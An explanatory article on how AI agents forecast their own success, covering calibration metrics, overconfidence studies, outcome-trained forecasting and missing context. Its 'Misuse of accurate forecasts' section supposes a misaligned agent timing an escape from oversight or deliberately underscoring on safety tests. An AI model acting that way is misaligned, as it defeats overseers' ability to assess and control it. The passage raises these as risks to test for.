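# Teaching AI agents to ask for missing context before they predict their own success

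## What a success forecast is and how it is judged

A success forecast is an AI agent's stated probability that it will complete a given task. People and software now hand whole jobs to such agents, and a failed attempt can waste money and time, or do damage, before anyone notices. A forecast made beforehand helps them decide whether to start. But the forecast depends on what the agent knows. If the user has not said which file to edit, or what counts as done, the agent may give a high probability of success for a task the user did not intend. It could avoid this by asking for the missing details before it makes a forecast. Researchers can measure whether agents learn to ask first, and whether their forecasts improve when they do. Several of the measures come from weather forecasting.

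### Agents, context and forecasts

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when software lets it issue commands or database queries, read the results and choose its next step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The same guide defines context as the set of tokens (words and pieces of words) that the model works from at a given moment. Context includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the conversation history and anything the tools have returned. Missing context is information relevant to the task that the agent has not received and has not yet found. The agent can sometimes find it alone, for example by opening a file, but sometimes only the user has it.

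*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) writes the forecast as P(IS), the probability "that I succeed". This is the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given an information state I. That state may include only the task description, or also the contents of a code repository. Two forecasts of the same task can therefore differ and both be right if they are based on different information.

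Experiments differ in how much the forecaster can see. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of small models on command-line tasks, each model received only the task instruction and a request for a number between 0 and 1, with no access to the computer it would work on. The researchers averaged five such answers per task and compared them with the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Kaddour and colleagues let the forecasting agent read the code and its version history, but not run or change anything.

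### A request with two readings

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its database and asks for a report on "active customers". The term has two readings. It could mean customers who bought something in the past 90 days, or customers who hold an open account. Among requests worded like this one, the first reading is right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. The agent assumes the first. If that is what the user meant, the agent produces a correct report 90% of the time, the other 10% being ordinary mistakes such as a faulty query. If the user meant the second, the report is always wrong. The agent's true chance of success is

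0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.54.

An agent that overlooks the ambiguity predicts a 0.9 chance of success. This is a fair estimate of its skill at producing the report it has in mind, but it may be wrong about which report the user wants. The user knows which reading is right, so only the agent is uncertain about it. The figure of 0.54 accounts for that uncertainty. Out of 100 requests that look the same to the agent, it picks the right reading in 60 and completes 54 of those.

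### Who uses the forecast

The simplest use of a success forecast is to help a person decide whether to delegate a task, by comparing the forecast with their own chance of success. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can pass a task to an AI system and then choose whether to check the result. When the AI is less likely to succeed than the worker, delegating without checking can lower the overall chance of success. An analyst who would get the customer report right 80% of the time would delegate it if the forecast were 0.9 but keep it if the forecast were 0.54. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also covers cases where the delegator is an orchestrator agent that passes work to a sub-agent.

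An agent can also use a forecast of its own success to decide whether to proceed, stop or hand over to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the rule for a simple case in which handing over has a fixed labour cost, a wrong action has a larger cost, and a correct action has none. The expected cost of acting is the chance of failure times the error cost, so the agent should act only if its chance of success is at least 1 − (labour cost ÷ error cost). If an error costs four times as much as handing over, the threshold is 75%. In the paper's model, the agent has already formed an answer when it decides, but the same arithmetic applies before an attempt if the attempt itself costs little.

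At that threshold, the two forecasts for the customer report lead to opposite actions. If the agent forecasts 0.9, it goes ahead, at a true expected cost of 0.46 × 4 = 1.84 units, compared with 1 unit for handing over. If it forecasts 0.54, it hands over the task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that expected cost rises as the estimates become more systematically biased, whether too high or too low.

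Errors in agents' forecasts matter more because agents appear to act on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. Given their stated probabilities of success, the models made roughly rational choices about which contracts to accept, but those probabilities were too high, which led to losses.

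### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. An agent that predicts a 0.9 chance of success on each of 100 requests like the one about active customers will succeed at 54, a gap of 0.36 between its forecast and its success rate.

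Real forecasts take many values, and expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps into one figure. The method is to sort the forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and to find the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the success rate. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (tasks in bin ÷ all tasks) × |success rate in bin − average forecast in bin|

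Suppose an agent faces 100 tasks, of which 50 are ambiguous like the customer report (true chance of success 0.54) and 50 are clear requests (true chance 0.9). It forecasts 0.85 for the ambiguous tasks and 0.95 for the clear ones. The gaps between forecast and true chance are 0.31 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the tasks, so ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.18.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) lists this among the most frequently mentioned weaknesses of ECE. An agent that forecasts 0.75 for the ambiguous tasks and 0.65 for the clear ones ranks them in the wrong order. With ten bins, its ECE is 0.23. With five bins, both forecasts fall in the same bin, the errors nearly cancel, and ECE drops to 0.02.

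### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well forecasts rank tasks that will succeed above tasks that will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen task that succeeds has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen task that fails, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses the same formula for agents' forecasts about which tasks are feasible, comparing feasible tasks with infeasible ones.

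In the set of 100 tasks, an agent that states the true chances forecasts 0.9 for 50 tasks, of which 45 succeed and 5 fail, and 0.54 for the other 50, of which 27 succeed and 23 fail. Pairing each of the 72 successes with each of the 28 failures gives 2,016 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 1,035 pairs and ties in 846. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (1,035 + 423) ÷ 2,016, or about 0.72. It is below 1 even with true probabilities because some clear tasks fail and some ambiguous ones succeed.

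AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. The agent that forecasts 0.95 and 0.85 has the same AUROC as the one that forecasts 0.9 and 0.54, though the first is badly overconfident. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) describes the measure as "indifferent to calibration".

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. For the customer report, the forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of

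0.54 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.46 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.0054 + 0.3726 = 0.378,

and the forecast of 0.54 has

0.54 × (1 − 0.54)² + 0.46 × (0 − 0.54)² ≈ 0.248.

A forecaster who knew nothing and always said 0.5 would score 0.25. The agent that overlooks the ambiguity does much worse than that, and the agent that sees it does only slightly better. This is because the expected score for a forecast f and a true chance p equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The second term is the penalty for a wrong forecast, which is 0.36² ≈ 0.130 for the agent that overlooks the ambiguity. The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is given what the agent knows. The agent cannot reduce it by changing the forecast, only by learning more, for instance by asking which reading the user meant.

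*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement does worse. The formula above shows that the Brier score is strictly proper, because (f − p)² is zero only at f = p. Many natural-looking rules are not, such as one that penalizes the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, the 0.9 forecast has an expected penalty of 0.468 and the honest 0.54 forecast has one of 0.497, so an agent trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

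In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters were "playing the system" instead of reporting what they expected. The original Brier score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern two-outcome version. In the paper's worked example, ten actual forecasts scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

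### Why an average is not enough

That constant 30% forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Similarly, 72 of the 100 tasks above succeed, so an agent that predicts 0.72 every time has an ECE of zero, even though its forecasts don't distinguish the tasks that succeed from those that fail.

| Forecast for clear tasks | Forecast for ambiguous tasks | ECE (ten bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
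|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.234 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.202 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.219 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.169 |

Suppose a manager can give the agent only 50 of the tasks. If the agent forecasts 0.72 for every task, the manager has to choose at random, and about 36 succeed. With the forecasts in either of the last two rows, the manager can pick the clear tasks, and about 45 succeed. Yet the constant forecast has a better Brier score than the overconfident agent in the third row, so a manager who compared only Brier scores would choose the wrong agent for this job.

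*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) reviews the standard decomposition, in which the average Brier score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes. Discrimination here is measured in Brier units and is not the same number as AUROC. Uncertainty is 0.72 × 0.28 ≈ 0.202 in every row. Miscalibration adds 0.032 to the score of the agent that always says 0.9, while discrimination subtracts 0.032 from the score of the agent that states the true chances.

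Resin also shows how looking at calibration error alone can mislead. A published method for recalibrating image classifiers had done very well on a measure of calibration error. On a dataset with 100 image classes, it cut the miscalibration part of the score by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled. In a milder case involving agents, Kaddour and colleagues used a fitted curve to rescale one model's estimates of whether finished code was correct, which cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. This rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so the model was no better at telling good code from bad. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) accordingly reports calibration and discrimination separately.

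### Before the attempt and after it

Much of the research on AI confidence concerns finished answers rather than forecasts. Kadavath and colleagues distinguished P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question before it proposes one, from P(True), the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct. Barkan and colleagues call these in-advance and after-the-fact confidence. Only in-advance confidence can let an agent skip an attempt that is likely to fail. Some models reason at length before they reply and can solve a short task while estimating their odds, so their estimate is no longer a forecast. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched that reasoning off for single-step tasks.

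Agents can also estimate their chance of success during the work. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trains agents to state at every step the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, given the history so far. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' confidence separates successes from failures mainly near the end, rising by 15 points on average in correct runs and falling by 6 in incorrect ones. Rabanser and colleagues measured agents that rated themselves after finishing, so their results are not direct evidence about forecasts.

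Waiting until the end to make a forecast may not help much when the request is ambiguous. Suppose the agent finishes the customer report, checks every query and finds no mistake. Even if the check is perfect, the chance that the report is the right one rises only from 0.54 to 0.6, because checking the work can't reveal which reading the user had in mind. An agent that can ask the user questions has a better opportunity to find out before it starts, and it then needs two forecasts. It makes a provisional forecast before asking for anything and uses it to decide whether to ask. It commits to a final forecast after asking or deciding not to.

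## Success forecasts made without asking

An agent that asks no questions has to base its success forecast on the task description, any files it can read and what it has learned about its own abilities. Researchers have measured such forecasts for trivia questions, programming, command-line work and simulated housework. The agents nearly always overestimate their success, though most rank tasks by how likely they are to succeed somewhat better than random guessing would. Training can bring the average forecast close to the true success rate and slightly improve the ranking.

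### Early work on trivia questions

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer to a question. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If it gave 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, they added the question to the training data 30 times, labelled "I know" in 20 copies and "I don't know" in 10. Using a small extra output layer, the model learned to predict the label from the question alone. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, became well calibrated on new trivia questions and reached an AUROC of 0.86.

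The skill carried over only partly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems well (AUROC 0.93), Python programming problems less well (0.69) and story completions barely better than chance (0.61). Its probabilities on unfamiliar tasks were often far off, and usually too low. On story completion its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 0.5. When the researchers added story completion and the other task types to the training data, its story-completion score improved to 0.11.

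Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) reflected a particular model's knowledge or just the difficulty of the question. They took two models of equal size trained on different text and picked out the questions that only one of them could answer. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions it could answer, but only by about 6 percentage points, which suggests that much of the estimate reflected how hard the question was for models in general.

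In another test, the researchers asked the model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its P(IK) was 18%. When they placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, even though the model had been trained only on questions without added context. Across many trivia questions, a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones. Hints had a similar effect on mathematics problems, although irrelevant hints lowered P(IK) and hints that led to a wrong answer partly misled the model. The estimate responded to new information, but the researchers chose and supplied that information.

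### Forecasts from the task description

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a task and gave the percentage chance that it would solve it in a single attempt. The researchers warned the model that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model attempted the task in a separate run.

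Every model overestimated its success rate despite the warning. Most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance (AUROC above 0.5), but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. The Claude models were a partial exception, since each more capable model was less overconfident and AUROC also appeared to rise. But most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models.

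*Blind Spots*, from October 2026, found the same overconfidence on command-line tasks. It compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2. The table shows results on TBLite, a set of 100 tasks. The last column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had forecast its own overall success rate for every task.

| Model | Success rate | Average forecast | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
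|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.24 |

All three models would have scored better with the constant forecast, although it relies on a success rate that isn't known in advance for a new kind of task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89 tasks, the models lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so their overconfidence grew by 2 or 3 points.

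On one task that involved logging in to a web service with a token, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. This is a single case, but it fits Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that a model's estimate can follow how hard a task looks more closely than the model's own ability.

A sample of a model's work may be a better guide to its skill than its own opinion. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave four older models descriptions of 31 data tables and asked how well they could predict one column from the others. The pattern of the models' actual predictions indicated how well they would do more reliably than these ratings did, even before anyone had checked the predictions against the right answers.

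The best evidence for more recent models comes from a robot simulation. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in November 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6.1. Each model controlled a simulated body in indoor scenes and attempted 100 tasks, from simple gestures to sequences such as washing its face and then eating bread. Before acting, it listed the requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that the list would be exactly right.

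The models generally expected near-complete success at first. They lowered their expectations as they worked, but afterwards still overestimated what they had achieved. AUROC for the probabilities they gave beforehand ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, which is better than the results for coding agents below, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues scored whether the list was right, so a model that correctly expected to fail part of a task counted as correct. Their tasks also varied widely in difficulty, which makes ranking easier. However, they also made actions go wrong at random in about half the runs, which made forecasting harder because no forecaster could have known beforehand which runs would be affected.

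### Forecasts during and after the work

An agent that has read the code and started work knows more than one that has seen only a description, so its estimates might be expected to improve. Kaddour and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Separate agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success at different times:

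- before the attempt, after reading the task and the existing code;
- a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through, after reading the record of the work so far;
- after the attempt, by reviewing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code);
- after the attempt, with instructions to look for bugs before giving a number.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
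| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After an ordinary review, Gemini 3 Pro had the largest gap between predicted success (77%) and actual success (22%). Its forecasts before the attempt were even further off, averaging 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

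For all three models, forecasts made before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work. But with only 100 tasks, the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's pre-attempt AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75, and none of the differences between the two methods is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch leads the reviewer to give less weight to the task's difficulty.

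Polling several models would not have solved the problem. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the three models agreed beforehand on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

The instruction to look for bugs lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 points and gave the best calibration for every model. A lower average can come from general pessimism or from finding real faults. For GPT-5.2-Codex it looks like pessimism, because its estimates fell by almost the same amount for working patches (11 points) as for faulty ones (12 points). Gemini 3 Pro's estimates fell by 18 points for faulty patches and 5 for working ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 16 and 8. This would be expected if the reviewers had found real bugs, but the differences are not statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a patch an 85% chance of success.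 The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave the patch 25%, and it did fail. This kind of review needs a finished patch, so it can't prevent a wasted attempt.

Estimates made during the work fell as it progressed. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, well below its true success rate of 27%. Its estimates fell more in attempts that succeeded (46 points on average) than in attempts that failed (38 points), so a larger drop did not indicate failure.

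In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues saw mostly the opposite trend. Ten OpenAI and Claude models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier collection of software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of eventual success. The researchers told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models ranked tasks by their chance of success significantly better after finishing than after the first tool call. Models that reason at length before replying did no better than the others.

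The Sonnet models' ranking of tasks by confidence improved at first and then declined. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, which raised AUROC. Later, it also rose gradually on the tasks they would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting point.

The difference in drift may come from who made the estimates. Barkan and colleagues had the working agent judge its own chances, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge them from the record. In both experiments, seeing more of the work changed the average estimate a good deal without reliably improving the ranking.

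### Nine contracts with feedback

The remaining experiment by Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents can learn their limits from results. A model received nine of the coding contracts described earlier, one at a time, with $1 to win or lose on each. For each contract, it gave its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code had passed. All of this stayed in its context for the contracts that followed.

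The researchers built 512 sequences from a pool of 271 tasks that every model in their original group could solve and a pool of 193 that none of them could. Half the contracts came from each pool, so a model would break even on average by accepting every contract or by declining every one. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

At the ninth contract, every model's average success forecast was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, accepting about half of its offers by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience.

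These models earned more without getting much better at ranking the contracts. A model can do this by keeping the same ranking and accepting fewer contracts. Suppose it can solve 65% of the contracts in the half it rates highest. If it accepts every contract, it breaks even. If it accepts only the higher-rated half, it earns an average of $0.65 − $0.35 = $0.30 per contract accepted, or $0.15 per contract offered.

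Barkan and colleagues examined whether the models' choices made sense given their stated probabilities. An agent that aims only to maximize average profit should accept a $1 contract whenever it estimates its chance of success at above 50%. A cautious agent can reasonably require a higher chance, and its cut-off can depend on how much it has already won or lost. The researchers therefore looked for the cut-off that best separated accepted from declined contracts at each running total of profit or loss. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all of the models' decisions.

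From the cut-offs, they worked out how much the models valued money. At a forecast exactly equal to the cut-off p, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is the running total in dollars and u(w) is its utility, or how much the agent values having that total. The scale is arbitrary, so the researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If a model with a total of zero has a cut-off of 80%, the equation gives 0.8 + 0.2 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −4. Losing the first dollar matters four times as much to this model as winning it. Repeating the calculation gives the utility of every other total.

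Every model's utility rose with money, as it should for a rational agent trying to make a profit. All the models were also averse to risk, which raised the forecast they needed to accept a contract. A small reduction can push many forecasts below a high cut-off, which explains how Claude Sonnet 3.5 could decline so many more contracts after lowering its forecasts only slightly. The instructions may have added to the caution, because they told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

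The models were therefore following a sensible rule, and it was their inflated forecasts that led them to accept contracts they should have declined.

Agents in another study learned even less from experience. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents tried to improve an algorithm and predicted a range for each new version's score. The actual score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the set-up, and when it fell outside, it was usually worse than predicted. The predictions never became more accurate during a run.

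### Training forecasts on outcomes

Unlike Kadavath and colleagues' model, the agents in these later studies had not been specifically trained to predict their own success. In October 2026, Hathidara reported training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to do this. The main experiment used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step, the agent wrote its next action and rated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed from 0 to 100.

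The training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. One round worked like this:

1. The agent attempted each of four tasks six times.
2. Each attempt ended in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0). That outcome became the label for every step in the attempt.
3. Each step's confidence c, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, earned a Brier reward of 1 − (c − Y)².
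4. The method compared each attempt's outcome and each step's reward with the averages for the six attempts, then adjusted the model to make the better steps more likely.

A confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99 if the attempt succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. If the agent succeeds in one attempt out of six, the constant confidence with the highest average score is 1/6. The simulation records whether the agent completed the task, so nobody has to label outcomes by hand.

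The reward also included a small bonus for writing the number in the right format and another that affected how spread out the numbers were. Hathidara tried four versions of the full reward for 120 rounds each, and trained a control agent with the format bonus but without the Brier reward. Because the outcome also counted in the comparison, the same updates trained the agent both to act and to forecast.

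The exact formula for rewarding accuracy seems to matter little for ranking. Hathidara compared six formulas in a separate experiment on recorded sessions from a simulated online shop. One was the plain distance between forecast and outcome, which encourages exaggerated forecasts but can leave their order intact. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a reward for accuracy.

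### Learning the base rate

In ALFWorld, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The agent could have achieved most of this improvement by lowering all its confidence estimates, without getting better at predicting which attempts would succeed. Before training, its average confidence was 0.48, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful attempts. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts had more steps. After training, average confidence was between 0.08 and 0.16.

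The table compares the agents with a forecaster that always predicts the untrained agent's overall success rate (the base rate).

| | Untrained agent | Trained agents | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 | 0 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 | 0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 | 0.161 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 | 0.50 |

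The constant forecast has a lower calibration error than every trained agent. Its Brier score over all steps is about the same as theirs, and the small differences in the table mean little because the base rate varied slightly between agents. The trained agents do slightly better in the first three steps.

The bonus for spreading out the numbers may explain why some calibration error remained. In one version of the reward, the bonus was 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest when the stated confidence c is 0.5. With this bonus, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If the true chance of success is p, the agent earns the most on average by stating (p + 0.2) ÷ 1.4. For a true chance of 0.057, that is 0.18, and the agent trained with this version stated an average confidence of 0.16.

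AUROC is better evidence that the agent learned something about individual tasks. At the first step, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while the control agent, trained only on the format, stayed at 0.57. The agent states its first confidence along with its first action, before the simulation has responded, so it is close to a true forecast. In a check with randomness switched off, the untrained agent gave exactly 50 at the first step of all 64 tasks. Training made its first forecasts vary by task.

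The trained forecasts would be somewhat useful in practice. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training improved the agent's forecasts but not its overall success rate, which stayed between 19% and 20%.

Hathidara put most weight on the early steps because confidence later in an attempt is hard to interpret. Successful attempts in ALFWorld tend to be short, so the number of steps taken so far is a good predictor of failure. A score based only on the step number had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than that of any trained agent. At the first step, the step number is the same for every attempt, so it can't predict which ones will fail.

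### Which tasks fail, and which attempts

High confidence can mean that a task is easy or that a particular attempt is going well. To tell these apart, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The trained agents' confidence distinguished the two no better than chance at the first step, with no reliable improvement over the first three steps. The agents had learned which tasks they would probably fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail.

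This is partly unavoidable, because all attempts at a task begin with the same text. At the first step, the agent can tell them apart only by the action it has just chosen. The training method also favours learning about tasks over learning about individual attempts. When all six attempts at a task fail, every step has the same label, and the updates lower the agent's confidence throughout. The agent learns that the task is hard but sees no example of how a good attempt differs from a bad one.

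The test may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement. For any given agent, only 15 to 20 of the 128 evaluation tasks produced both successes and failures.

Results were more encouraging in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. AUROC between attempts at the same game rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but it did not rise over whole attempts. A comparison with an agent trained only on the format left it unclear whether the Brier reward caused the early gains.

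All these results come from a small model that failed most of its tasks. Hathidara repeated the ALFWorld experiment with a model twice the size, and AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance. A frontier model that succeeds most of the time would have a different base rate to learn and fewer failures to learn from.

### Misuse of accurate forecasts

Barkan and colleagues point out that accurate self-prediction could also make an agent more dangerous. In a cyberattack, a failed action can alert the defenders, so an agent that can predict which actions will fail is more useful to an attacker.

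The ability to predict its own success would also help a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If it were trying to escape oversight, it could wait until it was likely to succeed. It might also try to hide its abilities by deliberately scoring low on a safety test. To hit a particular score, it would have to predict which questions it could answer. An overconfident agent would score lower than it meant to, and the testers might notice.

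Barkan and colleagues conclude that overconfidence limits several of these risks for now, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly. Hathidara's method is one way this could happen, since it needs only tasks whose outcomes a computer can check. There is still a strong case for training agents to forecast better when people use those forecasts to decide what to delegate, but developers have reason to test forecasting ability as they do other potentially dangerous abilities.

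### Facts absent from the input

Training on outcomes can teach an agent how often it succeeds at similar-looking tasks, but it can't supply facts missing from the input. With enough practice on requests like the one about active customers, an agent would learn to forecast 0.54 instead of 0.9, which would remove the overconfidence. But users who mean different things type the same words, so the agent must give them all the same forecast. Its AUROC on these requests would be 0.5, however long it trained. The same problem occurs at the first step of attempts at the same ALFWorld task.

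Even to correct its forecast to 0.54, the agent would need to train on many ambiguous requests, each scored by whether the result matched what the user meant. Benchmarks seldom provide this. BigCodeBench, for example, gives self-contained instructions and checks the code against fixed tests. An agent trained only on such tasks would learn how often it makes programming mistakes, but it could still forecast 0.9 for the customer report.

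More reasoning about the same input may not help much either. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents overestimated their own scores on average, and that more information about the task reduced the error while more reasoning effort had virtually no effect. The model's estimate for the rodeo question also changed with new information, but its low P(IK) had already indicated that something was missing. When a request has two readings, the agent may have no such sign, because it can produce a complete and plausible report under either one.

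Sometimes an agent recognises what information it lacks. One task in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the attempt, one agent forecast a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was getting the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath the browser, without an outside reference. The agent that reviewed the finished patch gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed. The experiment gave the first agent no way to ask for the setting's name.

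## Recognising which inputs success depends on

An agent can ask for a missing fact only if it recognises that the fact matters. Most requests leave out many details, and asking about all of them would waste the user's time, so the agent should ask only about those that success depends on. Researchers can identify these details by removing information from a complete request and checking whether the task still succeeds. A deployed agent has only the incomplete request, so it has to infer what is missing.

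### The removal test

A researcher can test whether success depends on an input by taking a task that the agent can complete, withholding the input and running the agent again. If the agent now fails every time, the input is outcome-critical. If the agent succeeds as often as before, it either didn't need the input or worked it out from something else.

Suppose the user who wants a report on active customers adds that this means customers with an open account. The agent then gets the report right 90% of the time. Without the definition, it assumes the user means customers with recent purchases and always gets the report wrong, so the definition is outcome-critical for this user. Removing the definition makes no difference for a user who did mean recent purchases, because the agent assumes that anyway. The result of a test on one request therefore depends partly on whether the agent's default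 matches what that user wanted. Over many such requests, removing the definition lowers the success rate from 90% to the 54% calculated earlier. This average is the better guide for an agent that can't tell which kind of user it is working for.

Agents vary from run to run, so one failure without an input is weak evidence that success depends on it. An agent that still succeeds 30% of the time without the input has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing three runs in a row. It takes nine runs to bring that probability below 5%.

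Removing one input at a time can also hide a dependence. If a file name appears in both the request and an attached note, the agent can succeed with either one and fails only when both are missing.

### An automated version

Pu, Lee and colleagues at the data company Scale AI automated the test in *LHAW* (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows, February 2026), starting from three existing benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, SWE-bench Pro contains the kind of coding problems that Kaddour and colleagues used, and MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can choose and use tools from many connected services.

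The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model divides a complete request into segments, each holding one piece of information. It labels each segment by type and scores its importance.
2. The model rewrites the request with one or two of the segments removed.
3. An agent attempts the incomplete task three times, and the results determine how the researchers classify it.

Pu and colleagues derived four types of information from the ways agents failed at office tasks.

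| Type | What the agent doesn't know | Example of an incomplete request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as done | "Write the summary", with no reader or length |
| Constraint | Which rule, limit or method to apply | "List top customers", with no measure of "top" |
| Input | Which file, data source or tool to use | "Use the latest dataset", with no location |
| Context | Background such as jargon or business rules | "Send the report to the team", with no team named |

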